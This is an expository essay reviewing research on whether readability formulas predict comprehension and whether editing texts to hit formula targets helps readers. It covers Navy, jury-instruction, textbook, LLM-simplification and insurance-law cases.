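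One reason for the meager results may be that many long or rare words aren't hard. Nagy and Anderson estimated in 1984 that about 139,000 of the 240,000 different words in printed school English are compounds or derivatives that readers can work out from the parts, such as "rustproof" and "unladylike". Replacing "helplessness" with a shorter word improves a score, but Anderson and Davison think most children can read such words by fifth or sixth grade. They expect mainly the weakest quarter to struggle, because those children have difficulty breaking words into parts. This fits the Navy's fourth experiment, in which only the weaker readers gained from simpler words.

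An editor often cannot replace technical terms without changing the subject. *Effect of Alterations in Prose Style on the Readability of College Texts* (1982) reports an experiment with two 1,000-word college-level science passages. The researchers wrote seven simpler versions by replacing rare nontechnical words, shortening sentences, restructuring sentences or combining these changes. High school seniors read the passages, and none of the changes made a difference on any of five measures of difficulty. The revisions had left the essential content unchanged, and the researchers suggest that making a text easier may require dealing with things like unfamiliar concepts.

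### Changing only the sentences

Shortening the sentences improved the Navy readability scores three times as much as simplifying the words did, but it never significantly improved comprehension. In several comparisons, recruits did slightly worse with the shorter sentences, though the differences could be due to chance.

The one passage that Duffy and U'Ren printed in all four versions suggests why. It describes Spanish soldiers creeping out of a city at night after a battle. The original has seven sentences, and the version with simpler sentences has 21. One sentence about the cloudy night and the rain became three, the last of which is "It fell without intermission." Later in the original, the soldiers congratulate themselves on having escaped. The new version doesn't mention the escape until the sentence after the congratulations, so the reader has to infer the connection.

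Leslie Olsen and Rod Johnson analyzed the passages in 1989 and found that the revision's short sentences kept introducing new subjects. The original stays with the Spaniards, while the revision moves from the rain to the street to a corpse to a heap of the dead, making it hard to tell what the passage is about. Olsen and Johnson concluded that the revision's intended and unintended effects had cancelled each other out. The simpler words also caused problems. The revision replaced the "van" of the army, meaning the troops at the front, with the "look-out", which has a different meaning.

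This criticism limits what the experiments show about short sentences in general, because a good writer who prefers short sentences wouldn't produce this passage. Duffy and U'Ren wanted to test readable-writing revision, which they distinguish from writing to the formula by the writer's attitude, meaning whether the writer looks for a good short word or just any short word. They added and removed connectives and pronouns to keep the stories flowing. But their rule that every sentence must be simple and have no more than two phrases leaves little room for judgment, and the result reads a lot like writing to the formula. The experiments are still a fair warning for someone who must meet a target score, since a strict rule is a tempting way to reach it.

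Experiments on connectives also give evidence against splitting sentences by rule. Anderson and Davison describe a 1984 study by Irwin and Pulver, who tested third-, fifth- and eighth-graders and college students on sentences such as one about Americans who moved to Mexico with their slaves because Mexico allowed slavery. Both good and poor readers generally understood the cause better when "because" joined the two statements than when each stood alone as a short sentence. However, third- and fifth-graders had trouble when the sentence began with "because", even though this put the cause before the effect.

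Shorter sentences may still help weak readers. In preliminary results from a study by Davison, Wilson and Hermon, seventh-graders understood texts with long sentences as well as texts with short ones, except for the weakest third of readers. Irwin and Pulver found no such difference between weak and strong readers, so this remains uncertain.

### Klare's review and the case for revision

Not all of these experiments failed. In 1976 Klare reviewed 36 experiments that had changed a text's readability and measured comprehension. He summarized them at a military workshop two years later, in a paper published in *Tri-Service Literacy and Readability* (Curran, 1980).

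| Result | Published studies | Theses and dissertations | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant improvement | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Mixed | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| No significant effect | 0 | 11 | 11 |

All nine published studies found a significant result, compared with 16 of the 27 theses and dissertations. Journals probably favored studies that found something, so someone who read only journals would have thought the case for revision much stronger than it was. But selective publication can't explain the 13 theses that found an improvement. Some of the revisions must have helped, because if revision never worked, chance alone would give a significant result in about one of every 20 studies, or roughly two of the 36.

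Bruce, Rubin and Starr (1981), in *Why Readability Formulas Fail*, cite a larger count from the same review, in which 39 of 65 studies had positive results. They call even this record unconvincing, and note that when researchers measured comprehension instead of reading speed, only half the results were positive, which agrees with the 19 of 36. Critics and defenders were looking at much the same record, in which revision worked about half the time. Neither count measures how large the improvements were.

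To find out why the results differed, Klare compared the experiments on 28 characteristics. He concluded that a revision is unlikely to show an effect if the readers are highly motivated, already know the subject or have plenty of time. Motivated readers can make up for difficult writing by working harder, provided they have time to reread or can keep the text in front of them during the test. He also thought a revision should simplify both words and sentences and take the text from above the readers' level to below it.

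An experiment by Fass and Schumacher, which Klare presented at the workshop, partly supports him. They gave 160 college freshmen a passage of about 1,000 words on enzymes, in a version with a Reading Ease score of either 61 or 31. The students had ten minutes to read and then 15 minutes to answer 15 questions. Half of them knew that the five best scorers would each win five dollars. Among students who didn't know about the prize, those with the easier version answered about two more questions correctly, a significant gain. Among those competing for the money, the gain was about 1.2 questions and not significant. Klare took this as the pattern he had predicted. The prize may well have made the wording matter less, but finding a significant gain in only one group doesn't establish that the two gains differ. There is clearer evidence that the easier version helped. As in the Navy's fourth experiment,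 the students did not know the questions while they read.

None of Duffy and U'Ren's experiments combined all of Klare's conditions, although they wrote that the experiments met every one. The second came closest. For its weakest readers, changing both words and sentences took the passages from about three grades above their level to about two below it, and time was short. The researchers also assumed that recruits had little knowledge of the topics and little motivation, though Klare had pointed out that being tested may itself motivate people. But these readers had the passage in front of them while they answered, which Klare listed among the things that can hide an effect. The fourth experiment took the passage away but allowed a slow reading, and the third had no time limit. Still, Klare had predicted the largest effect from changing both words and sentences, and in the fourth experiment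 this combination did worse than changing the words alone.

The best evidence that revision helps comes from a 1955 Air Force study by Klare and his colleagues. They wrote versions of training texts at about seventh-grade, 12th-grade and college-graduate level, kept all the technical terms, and had experts check that the content stayed the same. The 989 trainees remembered more from the easier versions, read them faster and liked them better. Trainees who already knew the subject gained little. Duffy later objected that comprehension improved only 8 percent for a drop of eight grades. Whether that gain justifies the editing depends on how many people will read the text. It may not for one lesson, but it easily could for a form that goes to a million households.

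Newspaper experiments found much larger effects on whether people kept reading. In 1947 Donald Murphy, the editor of *Wallace's Farmer*, printed two versions of the same article in different copies of one issue, changing only the readability. The easier version raised readership by 45 percent for an article on nylon and 60 percent for one on corn. The following year Charles Swanson gave one version of a story to 125 families and an easier version to another 125. Families with the easier version read 93 percent more paragraphs in total. The Navy experiments could not detect this benefit because recruits in a test hall have to finish the passage. Getting people to keep reading may be the most important benefit of readability for a leaflet that they are free to throw away.

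The Navy study also provides little evidence about people who read much worse than its recruits or who are reading in a second language. Crossley, Yang and McNamara, in *What's so simple about simplified texts?*, cite several studies in which second-language readers understood simplified texts better than the originals. They caution that many such studies did not control for other linguistic differences between the versions, so something besides simpler wording could have helped. The Navy researchers also did not use actual manuals, which depend on diagrams and layout as well as prose. Duffy and U'Ren accept that revision can help when readers don't know a large share of the words, the sentences are extremely complex and the task is more than looking something up. They write that a score can be an effective target in those cases, as long as the writer doesn't write to the formula.

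Klare suspected that in the successful revisions the researchers had, probably with considerable effort, "managed to change basic underlying causes of difficulty." He did not credit the shorter words and sentences themselves. The scores would have improved too, but another editor can't learn from them what the researchers changed.

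## Experiments that compared formula-guided rewriting with rewriting for meaning

If Klare was right, writers help readers more by looking for the causes of difficulty than by aiming at a score. The best way to test this is to give similar groups of readers three versions of a text: the original, a version with a better score, and a version that makes the meaning clearer. Few researchers have done this. Many more have compared only the original with a clearer version, though one can still check whether the clearer version also scored better.

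### Jury instructions

American judges explain the law to juries in instructions, which they often take from standard "pattern" texts. Judges and lawyers write these texts to be legally accurate, but jurors often misunderstand them. *Jury Instructions*, by Steele and Thornburg, describes an experiment in which people who heard pattern instructions scored no higher on a test than people who heard no instructions.

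In the late 1970s Robert and Veda Charrow studied which features of the language made jury instructions hard to understand. They asked 35 people on jury duty in Prince George's County, Maryland, to explain each of 14 pattern instructions in their own words. People can't accurately paraphrase what they haven't understood, although they may leave out things they have understood. The Charrows then rewrote the instructions without the words and constructions that seemed to confuse people, and tested them on 48 others. Comprehension rose by 35 percent overall, by 52 percent for an instruction on the use of evidence, and by 93 percent for one on agency, the law on when one person is responsible for what another does on their behalf.

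The confusing constructions included multiple negatives, passives, misplaced phrases, phrases beginning with "as to", and nouns formed from verbs, such as "recollection". The standard readability formulas don't directly count any of these. Rewriting made even the conceptually difficult instructions clearer. Steele and Thornburg consider this evidence against a common argument among lawyers that the law itself is too complex for rewriting to help. The result also complicates the most likely explanation of the Navy results, that the recruits struggled with the ideas, because jurors understood the same difficult ideas better when they were presented differently.

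Anderson and Davison report that the Charrows' study included a second revision, with simpler words and shorter sentences. Its readability score improved, but people recalled no more of it than of the original, and in some cases less. This result is less secure than the rest of the evidence because Steele and Thornburg, who describe the study in some detail, mention only the clearer revision.

According to Anderson and Davison, the successful revision cut distracting phrases, drew attention to the central ideas and made the structure of each sentence fit its content. It kept passives and embedded clauses only where the context supported them. Shortening words and sentences does not achieve these changes by itself.

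A sentence about contributory negligence (carelessness by an injured person that helped cause the injury) shows how little the improvement depended on length. In the original, it was "an essential factor in contributory negligence" that the negligence "contribute as a proximate cause of the injury". The revision begins "If the plaintiff was contributorily negligent" and later reads "he actually helped cause his own injury, through his own negligence". Both sentences have 17 words and, using a dictionary's syllable breaks, 32 syllables, so both get a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 13.3.

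The new sentence is about a person who did something rather than a factor and a cause. But it also drops "proximate", a legal term for a cause connected closely enough to the injury to count. Unless the rest of the instruction covers this condition, the new sentence is clearer partly because it omits some of the law.

Veda Charrow also compared three versions of a letter telling car owners about a recall. Bohn, in *Linguistic Complexity and Text Comprehension*, describes them as the original, a version adapted to 11th-grade readers with a readability formula, and a version that followed guidelines on organization, language and layout. The guideline version gave some context first, put the information in a logical order under informative headings, explained or avoided technical terms, and left out unnecessary words. It did best on both a multiple-choice test and a questionnaire about readers'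 opinions, contrary to what the formula predicted. Bohn gives no figures, and so much changed at once that nobody can tell which changes mattered most. The Government of Canada cites a similar case from Redish and Jarrett, in which the people who needed a document had more trouble understanding the version with the better readability score.

A group led by Amiram Elwork, Bruce Sales and James Alfini reported the largest gains. They had 314 paid volunteers from the voter rolls of Lincoln, Nebraska, watch a video of a judge reading instructions and then answer questions about the law. In a murder case, people answered 51 percent of the questions correctly after the pattern instructions, 66 percent after a first rewrite and 80 percent after a second. In another test, 18 juries watched a trial and deliberated. Jurors who had heard the pattern instructions then answered 40 percent of the questions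 correctly, while those who had heard rewritten ones answered 78 percent correctly.

These gains are many times larger than the few percentage points in the Navy experiments, probably partly because the original pattern instructions were so bad. Another reason is that Elwork's group could reorganize the material and replace abstract words with concrete ones, while the Navy researchers followed strict rules about word lists and sentence structure. Jurors also mostly have to rely on memory of what they hear, and the Navy's recruits gained most from simpler words when they had to rely on memory. However, Elwork's group also shortened sentences and avoided uncommon words, and those changes may have helped as part of the larger revision.

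Lawyers can do this kind of rewriting without a linguist. Steele and Thornburg, both lawyers, rewrote five Texas instructions, going through many drafts to avoid changing the law. They then played recordings to 60 people on jury duty in Dallas. Each person heard five instructions once, some in the pattern version and some rewritten, and paraphrased each one. The share of legally important points that they paraphrased correctly rose from 13 to 25 percent. The test was hard, because people had no facts of a case to help them and got no credit for a point they didn't mention. Still, the rewritten instructions were not very clear, even though the share of correct points almost doubled.

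A readability score sometimes improves along with the meaning. Randall (2019) quotes an instruction that reads "Failure of recollection is common. Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." The plain-English instructions that California adopted in 2003, which *Tackling Legalese* (2014) discusses, instead read "People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember." Sentence length rose from five words to 11, which alone would raise the Flesch–Kincaid grade by 2.3. But the shorter words lower it by 8.9, so the grade falls from 13.5 to 6.9. The lower grade is correct, since the new version is easier, but an editor who thought short sentences were the key to clarity would have found nothing to fix in the old one.

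### Clause order and connectives

Flesch–Kincaid gives a sentence the same score whatever order its words are in, but the order can matter a good deal to readers. The younger children in Irwin and Pulver's study had trouble when the "because" clause came first.

Anderson and Davison attribute this to memory. A reader has to keep an opening clause in mind until reaching the main clause, which may be too much for a young child. Kemper found that elderly adults with declining working memory also had more trouble recalling or paraphrasing sentences like "That the cookies were brown surprised me" than sentences in which such a clause came last. They had less trouble, though, when the awkward sentence expressed the most important information in the passage.

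Younger adults can usually cope with one such clause unless something else is also taxing their memory. Lyn Frazier and her colleagues tracked people's eye movements and found that they read "That people look at him strangely bothers Mary" more slowly than "It bothers Mary that people look at him strangely". The Flesch–Kincaid grades of the two sentences differ by only 0.3. The order made no difference in a similar pair of sentences about unregulated traffic, which had no pronoun such as "him" to work out.

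A clause inside another clause is harder still. Frazier reports that "That that men were appointed didn't bother the liberals" seems well formed to many readers, although it lacks the verb phrase needed to complete it. It has only nine words, and its Flesch–Kincaid grade level is between seven and eight. Yet people can understand a warning with the same kind of structure that begins "Since if you light a match the gas will explode". Anderson and Davison attribute this to the connectives "since" and "if", which show how the clauses are related.

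Other experiments also suggest that connectives help readers. In the mid-1970s, Pearson found that children preferred sentences with an explicit connective and understood them better than a series of short sentences without one. In 1980, Irwin extended this finding to somewhat longer texts, with fifth-graders and college students. She tested reversible relationships, in which either statement could be the cause of the other, as in the light-switch example.

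A connective helps most when the context doesn't make the relationship between ideas obvious. But adding one often worsens the readability score.

Kemper tested more directly whether a text's readability score or its need for inference matters more. Bohn reports that when Kemper used the Flesch formula to adapt texts to levels from seventh to eleventh grade, readers found the higher levels no more difficult. When she made texts that required more inferences, readers answered questions more slowly and less accurately.

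### Explanations that readers were missing

A text can also be hard because it assumes knowledge its readers lack. In 1984 Isabel Beck, Margaret McKeown and their colleagues revised two stories from basal readers, the graded books that American schools use to teach reading. They replaced ambiguous pronouns, clarified references to unfamiliar concepts and explained how the parts of the story were connected. Both skilled and less skilled third-graders remembered more of the central elements of the revised stories. According to Anderson and Davison, however, the revised stories scored one grade harder on the Fry scale, another formula based on sentence length and syllables.

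A school that chose books by readability score would therefore have picked the originals. The result is strong evidence that comprehension can improve while the score gets worse, though two stories are too few to show how often this happens.

Beck (1991) later did the same with history in *Revising Social Studies Text from a Text-Processing Perspective*, and found that students recalled more of the revised fifth-grade texts and answered more questions about them correctly. She has described one revision that turned a single sentence about the end of the French and Indian War into seven. The original assumed that children already knew there had been a war and could work out from a few words how long it lasted and who fought on each side. The new version starts earlier, with Britain and France both claiming some of the same land. Splitting the original sentence in two would have improved its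 readability score without adding the missing information.

Beck's team had to judge where children would get lost. Britton and Gülgöz (1991), in *Using Kintsch's Computational Model to Improve Instructional Text*, used a more systematic method, based on the psychologist Walter Kintsch's model of how readers connect each new statement to what they have already read. Where the text provides no connection, the reader has to infer one. Britton and Gülgöz used the model to find all such places in a 1,000-word text and repaired them. In an experiment with 170 undergraduates, those who read the repaired version recalled much more of it than those who read the original. *Designing learnable texts* (1999), a review of later studies that used this method on various texts and in different languages, also found that adding missing connections generally improved learning.

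People may recall more of a text without understanding how its ideas fit together. Britton and Tidwell (1991), in *Shifting Novices' Mental Representations of Texts Toward Experts'*, tested this understanding with the same repaired text, an account of the American bombing of North Vietnam from an Air Force history course. They chose the 12 most important concepts, such as "Robert McNamara", "military strategy" and "failure", and asked 83 Air Force recruits to rate how closely each of the 66 possible pairs was related. The text's author and seven experts rated the same pairs and largely agreed with one another. Recruits who had read the original gave ratings that correlated with those of the author and experts at only about 0.1, so they had learned almost nothing of the structure that the author intended. For recruits who had read the repaired version, the correlation was above 0.5.

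The ratings also showed what the recruits had misunderstood. Some thought the bombing campaign had been a resounding success, which Britton and Tidwell suggest may have been related to their being in the 11th day of basic training. Many were confused about McNamara's role. The researchers rewrote five of the text's 43 sentences to correct these misunderstandings. In a second experiment, with 160 recruits, the correlations rose to between 0.8 and 0.9.

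The recruits probably learned less than this last improvement suggests, because the researchers had rewritten the sentences about the concepts on which earlier recruits did badly and then gave the new recruits the same test. Still, only a few sentences needed changing, and a readability formula could not have found them. It could hardly have detected the improvement either, because even if each of the five sentences had grown by ten words, the average sentence length would have risen by little more than one word and the Flesch–Kincaid grade by less than half a point.

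### A large trial with a language model

Most of these experiments involved a few dozen or a few hundred people and a handful of texts. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger one at Google. The researchers randomly assigned 4,563 adults to read excerpts in their original form, in a version simplified by a language model, or in both. The 31 excerpts came from six areas, including medical research, law, personal finance and literature, and participants read only about areas in which they reported no educational background. The researchers wrote two multiple-choice questions for each excerpt, with five options each, without seeing the simplified versions.

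Among people who could look at the text while answering, those with the original got 44.3 percent of the questions right and those with the simplified version got 48.2 percent. The measured gain was 3.9 percentage points, but the true gain could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 6.3. The gain was about the same when people could not look back at the text. Overall, it was small, averaging about one extra correct answer per 26 questions, and close to the 3.3 points that the Navy's recruits gained from simpler words in their first experiment.

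But the gain was 14.6 points for the excerpts from medical research papers, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. The gains tended to be largest on the questions that people found hardest in the original.

People who read the simplified versions were also more confident in their answers and found the questions easier. Confidence rose significantly in more subject areas than accuracy did, and Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a good proxy for comprehension. The participants were paid survey-takers who may have hurried, so the results might differ for someone reading about their own illness.

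Guidroz and colleagues wanted the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to make a text easier to read without adding or losing information. In each of 824 rounds, other Gemini models tried out a set of instructions, scored the results and suggested improvements. The researchers chose the final instructions from the best sets. The score was a readability rating from 1 to 10 minus a penalty for errors. For the rating, the researchers used their own system, which they adjusted to agree with human ratings of 129 pairs of texts. They did not use Flesch–Kincaid because changes in its score correlated only weakly with people's judgments of whether a text had become easier.

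To calculate the penalty, a model divided the original into separate claims and checked whether each one appeared in the new version. A missing claim added two points, for example, and a false one added four. The researchers then divided the total by ten. Additions raised the penalty only if they were false or off topic. This may be why the simplified texts contain so many correct and relevant definitions, even though the stated goal was not to add information.

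The question with the largest gain, 38 points, was about a passage on a lung disease. The original has 90 words in four sentences, and the simplified version has 115 in seven. The simplified version explains that emphysema "damages the air sacs in the lungs" and that fibrosis is scarring. It also replaces "gas exchange is impaired" with a separate sentence saying that the lungs cannot exchange gases properly. The Flesch–Kincaid grade falls from about 19 to about 10.

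The simplified version added definitions, used plainer words and shortened the sentences, so the trial can't show which change made the difference. To separate them, researchers would need one version that adds definitions to the original sentences and another that shortens the wording without explaining anything. The size of the gain for medical texts suggests that the definitions mattered, since those texts contain many terms that the participants probably didn't know. But the medical texts also had the longest words to replace, so the plainer words may explain some of the gain.

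Both revisions added explanations, but the lung passage's score improved by more than eight grades, while Beck's children's stories scored a grade harder. The lung passage had such long words and sentences that the model could add definitions and still make both shorter on average. The stories already used short words and sentences, so there was little to shorten, and the added explanations made the score worse.

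## What editors did to school texts to reach a target grade

Most of the rewriting described so far was experimental, but American schoolbook publishers did it routinely because their customers wanted books at a particular grade level. Comparing their texts before and after editing shows how editors change prose when sales depend on its readability score.

### Why publishers aimed at a grade

Nearly all American elementary schools taught reading from basal readers, and many states approved textbooks statewide, so a single committee could decide a large order. Bruce and colleagues report that some states considered a series only if it met the criteria of certain readability formulas.

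In September 1982 the publishers' trade association brought 44 companies together with about 30 reading researchers who had criticized their books. *Researchers and Publishers Explore Ways To Correct Deficiencies in Reading Texts* (Walton, 1982) reports that the publishers accepted much of the criticism but said they had to sell to committees that relied on readability scores. Nancy Sargeant, the executive editor for reading at Houghton Mifflin, told the meeting, "We all know that shortening sentences and removing connectors lessens comprehension." But if a publisher tried to explain this to a committee, she said, its members would "think that you're explaining why your readability [score] isn't right."

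Anderson and Davison think instead that editors under pressure mistook correlation for causation and split sentences in the hope that this would help. Some editors probably did. Sargeant's remark suggests that others knew better and did it anyway. If so, explaining the statistics to editors would not have changed much unless buyers changed what they asked for.

Roger Farr of Indiana University, who was studying how states chose textbooks, told the meeting that reviewers had too little time to read the books closely and ended up counting things, such as the number of skills a series covered. "The criteria emphasize the existence of each item, not how well it's covered," he said. A readability score suits such reviewers because it is quick to read and looks objective.

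According to Andee Rubin, one of Bruce's co-authors, virtually all publishers used formulas in developing their texts, and they used them most freely in books for poor readers. Poor readers were therefore the most likely to get badly edited texts, and they also had the most to lose from them.

### How the editors changed the texts

Davison (1981), in *Readability*, thought it "rather inescapable" that a formula would influence the changes when someone had to revise a text for a certain level of reader. To see how, Davison and Kantor (1982), in *On the Failure of Readability Formulas to Define Readable Texts*, compared four original texts, mainly for adults, with versions that editors had adapted for less skilled readers. They asked what had probably motivated each change.

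Some of the editors' changes looked like attempts to reach a score. They had split complex sentences into their separate clauses and replaced vocabulary, which sometimes made the text harder to understand. Other changes barely affect the score, so they could not have come from the formula alone. Editors had made it clearer what a passage was about, put its ideas in a more logical order, allowed for what the new readers would not know, and chosen between constructions of similar length. Davison and Kantor found that the adaptations worked best when the editor acted as a "conscientious writer" instead of fitting the text to a level. They based this on their own analysis of the language, and called for experiments to find out what makes a text readable.

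Bruce and colleagues quote an example from a 1980 report by Davison, Kantor and four others on the Skillbuilders, a series published by Science Research Associates. In the original, a burned tree, if it gets the chance before the next fire, will "heal its own wounds by growing new bark over the burned part". The editor put a period after "wounds" and added, "It will grow new bark over the burned part." Splitting the sentence lowers the Flesch–Kincaid grade from 8.3 to 3.3, although the two versions have the same number of syllables and nearly the same words.

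As with the light switch, splitting the sentence removed the word that linked the two ideas, in this case "by". The sentence was supposed to teach children who don't yet know how trees heal, and without "by" they have less help seeing how the ideas connect.

*Preferences for and Comprehension of Original and Readability-Adapted Materials* (Green and Olsen, 1986) explains why editors who split sentences tend to drop connectives. A clause that begins with "because" cannot stand alone as a sentence. The editor could begin it with "This was because" instead, but that adds words, and the editor was trying to reduce the number of words per sentence.

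Green and Olsen studied two picture books that publishers had adapted for basal readers. In *The Secret Hiding Place*, a herd of hippos waits every morning for Little Hippo to wake up "so they could take care of him". In the adaptation, they wait for him to get up, and the reason becomes a separate sentence: "They wanted to take care of him." Both openings have 26 words, but the average sentence length drops from 13 words to nine. The reader now has to infer that the hippos waited because they were eager to look after him. The inference is easy, but a reader who misses it may not see later why the attention annoys Little Hippo.

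Replacing words did more damage to this story. In the original, Little Hippo wakes up cross, grumbles, "I don't want lily pads and corn," and wishes the others "wouldn't watch everything I do". In the adaptation, he doesn't want anyone to bring him food or take care of him. The adaptation cut the share of words not on a standard list of easy words from 16 percent to 8 percent. But it also turned Little Hippo's wish for a different breakfast and some privacy into a refusal of all food and care, which Green and Olsen think few seven-year-olds will recognize in themselves.

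The word list was a poor guide to which words children knew. When other researchers recorded first-graders talking, 24 percent of the 644 words the children used most were not among the 769 on the list. An editor who treated the list as a limit would have deleted words that first-graders used in conversation.

In the other book, *Benjy's Dog House*, the editors mostly cut. In the original, the family brings an apple barrel up from the cellar, steadies it with bricks, paints it and puts a blanket inside. The adaptation replaces this with "So Benjy's family made a dog house for him." At the end of the original, Benjy watches the children turn the barrel into a strawberry planter and knows he will never have to sleep in it again. The adaptation still says he knows this but omits the planter, so readers can't tell how he knows. Green and Olsen attribute such cuts to the formulas, and "barrel"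 is the kind of word an editor would want to remove. But the cuts also made the story 190 words shorter, and the publisher may just have wanted to save space.

All of these comparisons show exactly what an editor changed, and often which changes a formula would reward, but the editor's motive is a guess. I would trust them as examples, but they can't show how common the bad edits were. Davison and Kantor looked at only four texts, and Green and Olsen at two. Most of the critics also worked with one institution, the Center for the Study of Reading at the University of Illinois, which had been arguing against the formulas for years. Finding out how much such edits reduced comprehension requires testing readers.

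### Asking the readers

Green and Olsen did ask. In November 1982 they interviewed 58 second-graders at a public school in Rantoul, Illinois. Each child read the first part of one story in both versions, answered questions about which was harder, more interesting and so on, and chose a version to finish. For the other story, each child read only one version and answered open-ended questions about it aloud. The researchers retyped all the texts so that the layout would not sway anyone, and put the two versions for comparison on different colors of paper. (Four children said they liked one version better because of its color.)

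When asked which version they liked best, 33 children chose the original and 20 chose the adaptation, even though those who thought the original was harder outnumbered those who thought the adaptation was harder by two to one. Green and Olsen call the preference for the originals a strong tendency, but this overstates the evidence, because a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten if children had no preference.

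Most of the preference for the originals came from the dog story, where the vote was 19 to 8. That story had lost whole episodes, and several children said they liked the original because it was longer or had more in it. The hippo story had more of the split sentences and swapped words that are typical of writing to the formula, and the vote there was only 14 to 12.

Nine of the ten children who scored lowest on a vocabulary test preferred the original dog story, which would mean that the adaptation put off the children it was meant for. But when the researchers sorted the children by how well they had understood a story instead, the weakest group preferred the original by only five to three. Green and Olsen concede that it may be premature to generalize about ability, but they still do so in their conclusions.

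Children who read an original answered 55 percent of the comprehension questions correctly, and children who read an adaptation answered 56 percent. The editing had lowered the texts by one or two grades without measurably changing comprehension, which is similar to what the Navy experiments found. But with only about 25 children for each version, Green and Olsen could easily have missed a real difference of several points in either direction. So the study doesn't show publishers whether their edits helped or harmed comprehension.

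One word swap clearly did harm, in a document for adults. Ginny Redish, a specialist in clear documents, describes it in a 2019 article in the online magazine UXmatters. She was helping to revise an apartment lease for low-income tenants who had trouble reading, and the revisers had changed the heading "Security Deposit" to "Promise Money". All the formulas gave the new heading a better score because it has four syllables instead of seven and uses more common words.

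Redish and her colleagues paid several people at a community center to try both versions. The tenants read "promise money" more easily, but it upset them, and they asked what it was or said they had never heard of it. They had to sound out "security deposit", but then they relaxed, because everyone who rents an apartment has paid one.

This is an anecdote about a few people and a single heading, and Redish says that most of the other changes to the lease worked well. It is useful because the revisers were not trying to improve a score. They wanted tenants to understand what they were signing, but misjudged which words the tenants knew. Their revision would have passed a formula, and they discovered the mistake only because they asked.

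### Warnings to the people who bought the books

In 1981, Bruce and colleagues gave three reasons why they thought the formulas failed. The formulas leave out most of what makes a text hard, such as how many inferences it requires and how much it assumes the reader knows. Their statistical basis is weak, since researchers had checked many of them only against earlier formulas. People also use them to choose a book for a particular child and to guide a revision, neither of which the formulas can do.

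*Don't Forget the Bacon*, a picture book about a boy who muddles his mother's shopping list, shows how much a formula can leave out. Almost all its words are short and easy, and it scores at grade 2.7. Some fourth-graders still find it difficult because they have to work out when the boy is rehearsing the list and when he is trying to discover where he went wrong.

Bruce and his co-authors also list conditions that must hold for a readability score to be meaningful. The most relevant here is that the text is "honestly written", by which they mean that the writer was trying to communicate something, not to satisfy the formula. An adapted basal reader fails this condition because editors revised it to satisfy the formula. A buyer who saw "grade 2" on the cover could not tell whether the book was easy or had only been edited to score as if it were.

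They ended by doubting that formulas improve on a sensible person's intuition for any purpose. That goes further than their evidence. Green and Olsen, who criticized the formulas, cite a dissertation in which readability predicted fairly well which library books second-graders borrowed, and most library books aren't written to reach a target score.

In April 1985, Armbruster, Osborn and Davison warned school administrators about the formulas in *Readability Formulas May Be Dangerous to Your Textbooks*. They urged textbook committees and teachers to stop demanding books at specific readability levels, and publishers to stop writing to the formulas. They also showed that a book's grade level could depend on which formula was used and which passage was tested. One passage from a sixth-grade science textbook scored at grade 3.1 on the Spache formula, 4 on Gunning's, 4.2 on Dale–Chall and 7 on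 the Fry graph. A publisher could therefore have met either a fourth-grade or a seventh-grade target with the same text by choosing a different formula. Four passages from a single fifth-grade social studies book scored at grades 4, 7, 8 and 11 on the Fry graph.

Armbruster and colleagues imagine a textbook author explaining to sixth-graders why the pores of a leaf close at night. She first writes a paragraph of short statements: the light fades, photosynthesis slows, carbon dioxide builds up, the guard cells relax, the openings close. Then, for her own satisfaction, she writes a second version with "because", "thus" and "consequently" in it, but has to discard it. The first version scores at grade 5.5 on the Flesch–Kincaid formula and the second at 8.2. The second version also adds that the leaf keeps producing carbon dioxide in the dark. Without that fact, the explanation makes little sense,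 even with connectives. The example is invented, so it isn't evidence of what publishers printed, but it shows how a limit on the score can lead a writer to leave out facts as well as connectives.

Some buyers did change their demands. In its 1987 guidelines, California told publishers not to manipulate reading textbooks to fit readability formulas, and Texas followed in 1990. According to *An Examination of Current Text Difficulty Indices with Early Reading Texts*, formulas have not been central to the design of reading programs since then. This fits Sargeant's account that the editors had been waiting for permission.

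The Common Core, a set of school standards that most states adopted from 2010, brought back target ranges for text difficulty, often stated as Lexiles, a commercial scale. In *How Publishers Can Screw Up the Common Core* (2014), the literacy researcher Shanahan agreed with a reader who suggested that publishers leave a good text alone even if its Lexile was slightly off target, and said he would go further. *Revisiting the Readability of K–8 Science Textbooks* (Szabo, Sinclair and colleagues, 2023) examined the two best-selling science series on the Texas list and faulted the publishers because the books for every grade except the eighth scored two to three grades too high.

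## Readability scores in law and official rules

By 1990, California and Texas had told textbook publishers to stop writing to fit readability formulas. Most American states still require insurers' documents to meet a minimum readability score, and some have recently extended the requirement to more documents.

### Why regulators want a formula

Duffy and U'Ren explain why clear writing might need a law. Few people choose an insurance policy or a radar set for its documents, so a company that pays for clearer writing raises its costs and gains little. A legally binding rule could change this, but only if someone can check whether a document complies.

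The best way to check whether a text is readable is to test it on readers, but that takes a lot of time. If 30 sailors had spent five minutes on each of the 400,000 manual pages that the Navy added or revised every year, the testing would have taken a million hours a year, the full working time of about 500 people. Expert judges would take less time, but they disagree about which texts are easier to understand, and experienced writers give contradictory advice. A formula is quick to apply, and in principle it gives the same answer no matter who applies it.

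The Navy could have saved most of those hours by testing only a sample of pages. But an insurance regulator has to decide whether a particular policy may go on sale, and can't do that by testing a sample of policies. An insurer also wants to know in advance whether its policy will pass. Duffy and U'Ren cite a 1979 report by Pressman that two-thirds of the states requiring clear writing in consumer documents had made a readability score the criterion.

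### The insurance commissioners' model act and Florida's law

Many of the insurance laws follow a 1978 model law from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organization of state insurance regulators. NAIC model laws take effect only where a state adopts them. The *Life and Health Insurance Policy Language Simplification Model Act* (1995) sets a minimum score of 40 on Flesch Reading Ease, or an equivalent score on a comparable test. It also requires ten-point type and, in longer policies, a table of contents or an index.

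Under the model act, an officer of the insurance company signs a certificate that the policy reaches the required score, or that it falls short but deserves approval anyway. The state's commissioner can ask for proof, and can accept a lower score "in his sole discretion". An insurer may not issue a policy that fails, but the act sets no fine.

A score of 40 is a lenient standard. It counts as college level on Flesch's scale, while the average American adult reads at about a seventh-grade level. But the standard auto policy that Flesch scored got only 10, so an insurer starting from there would have had to rewrite a lot.

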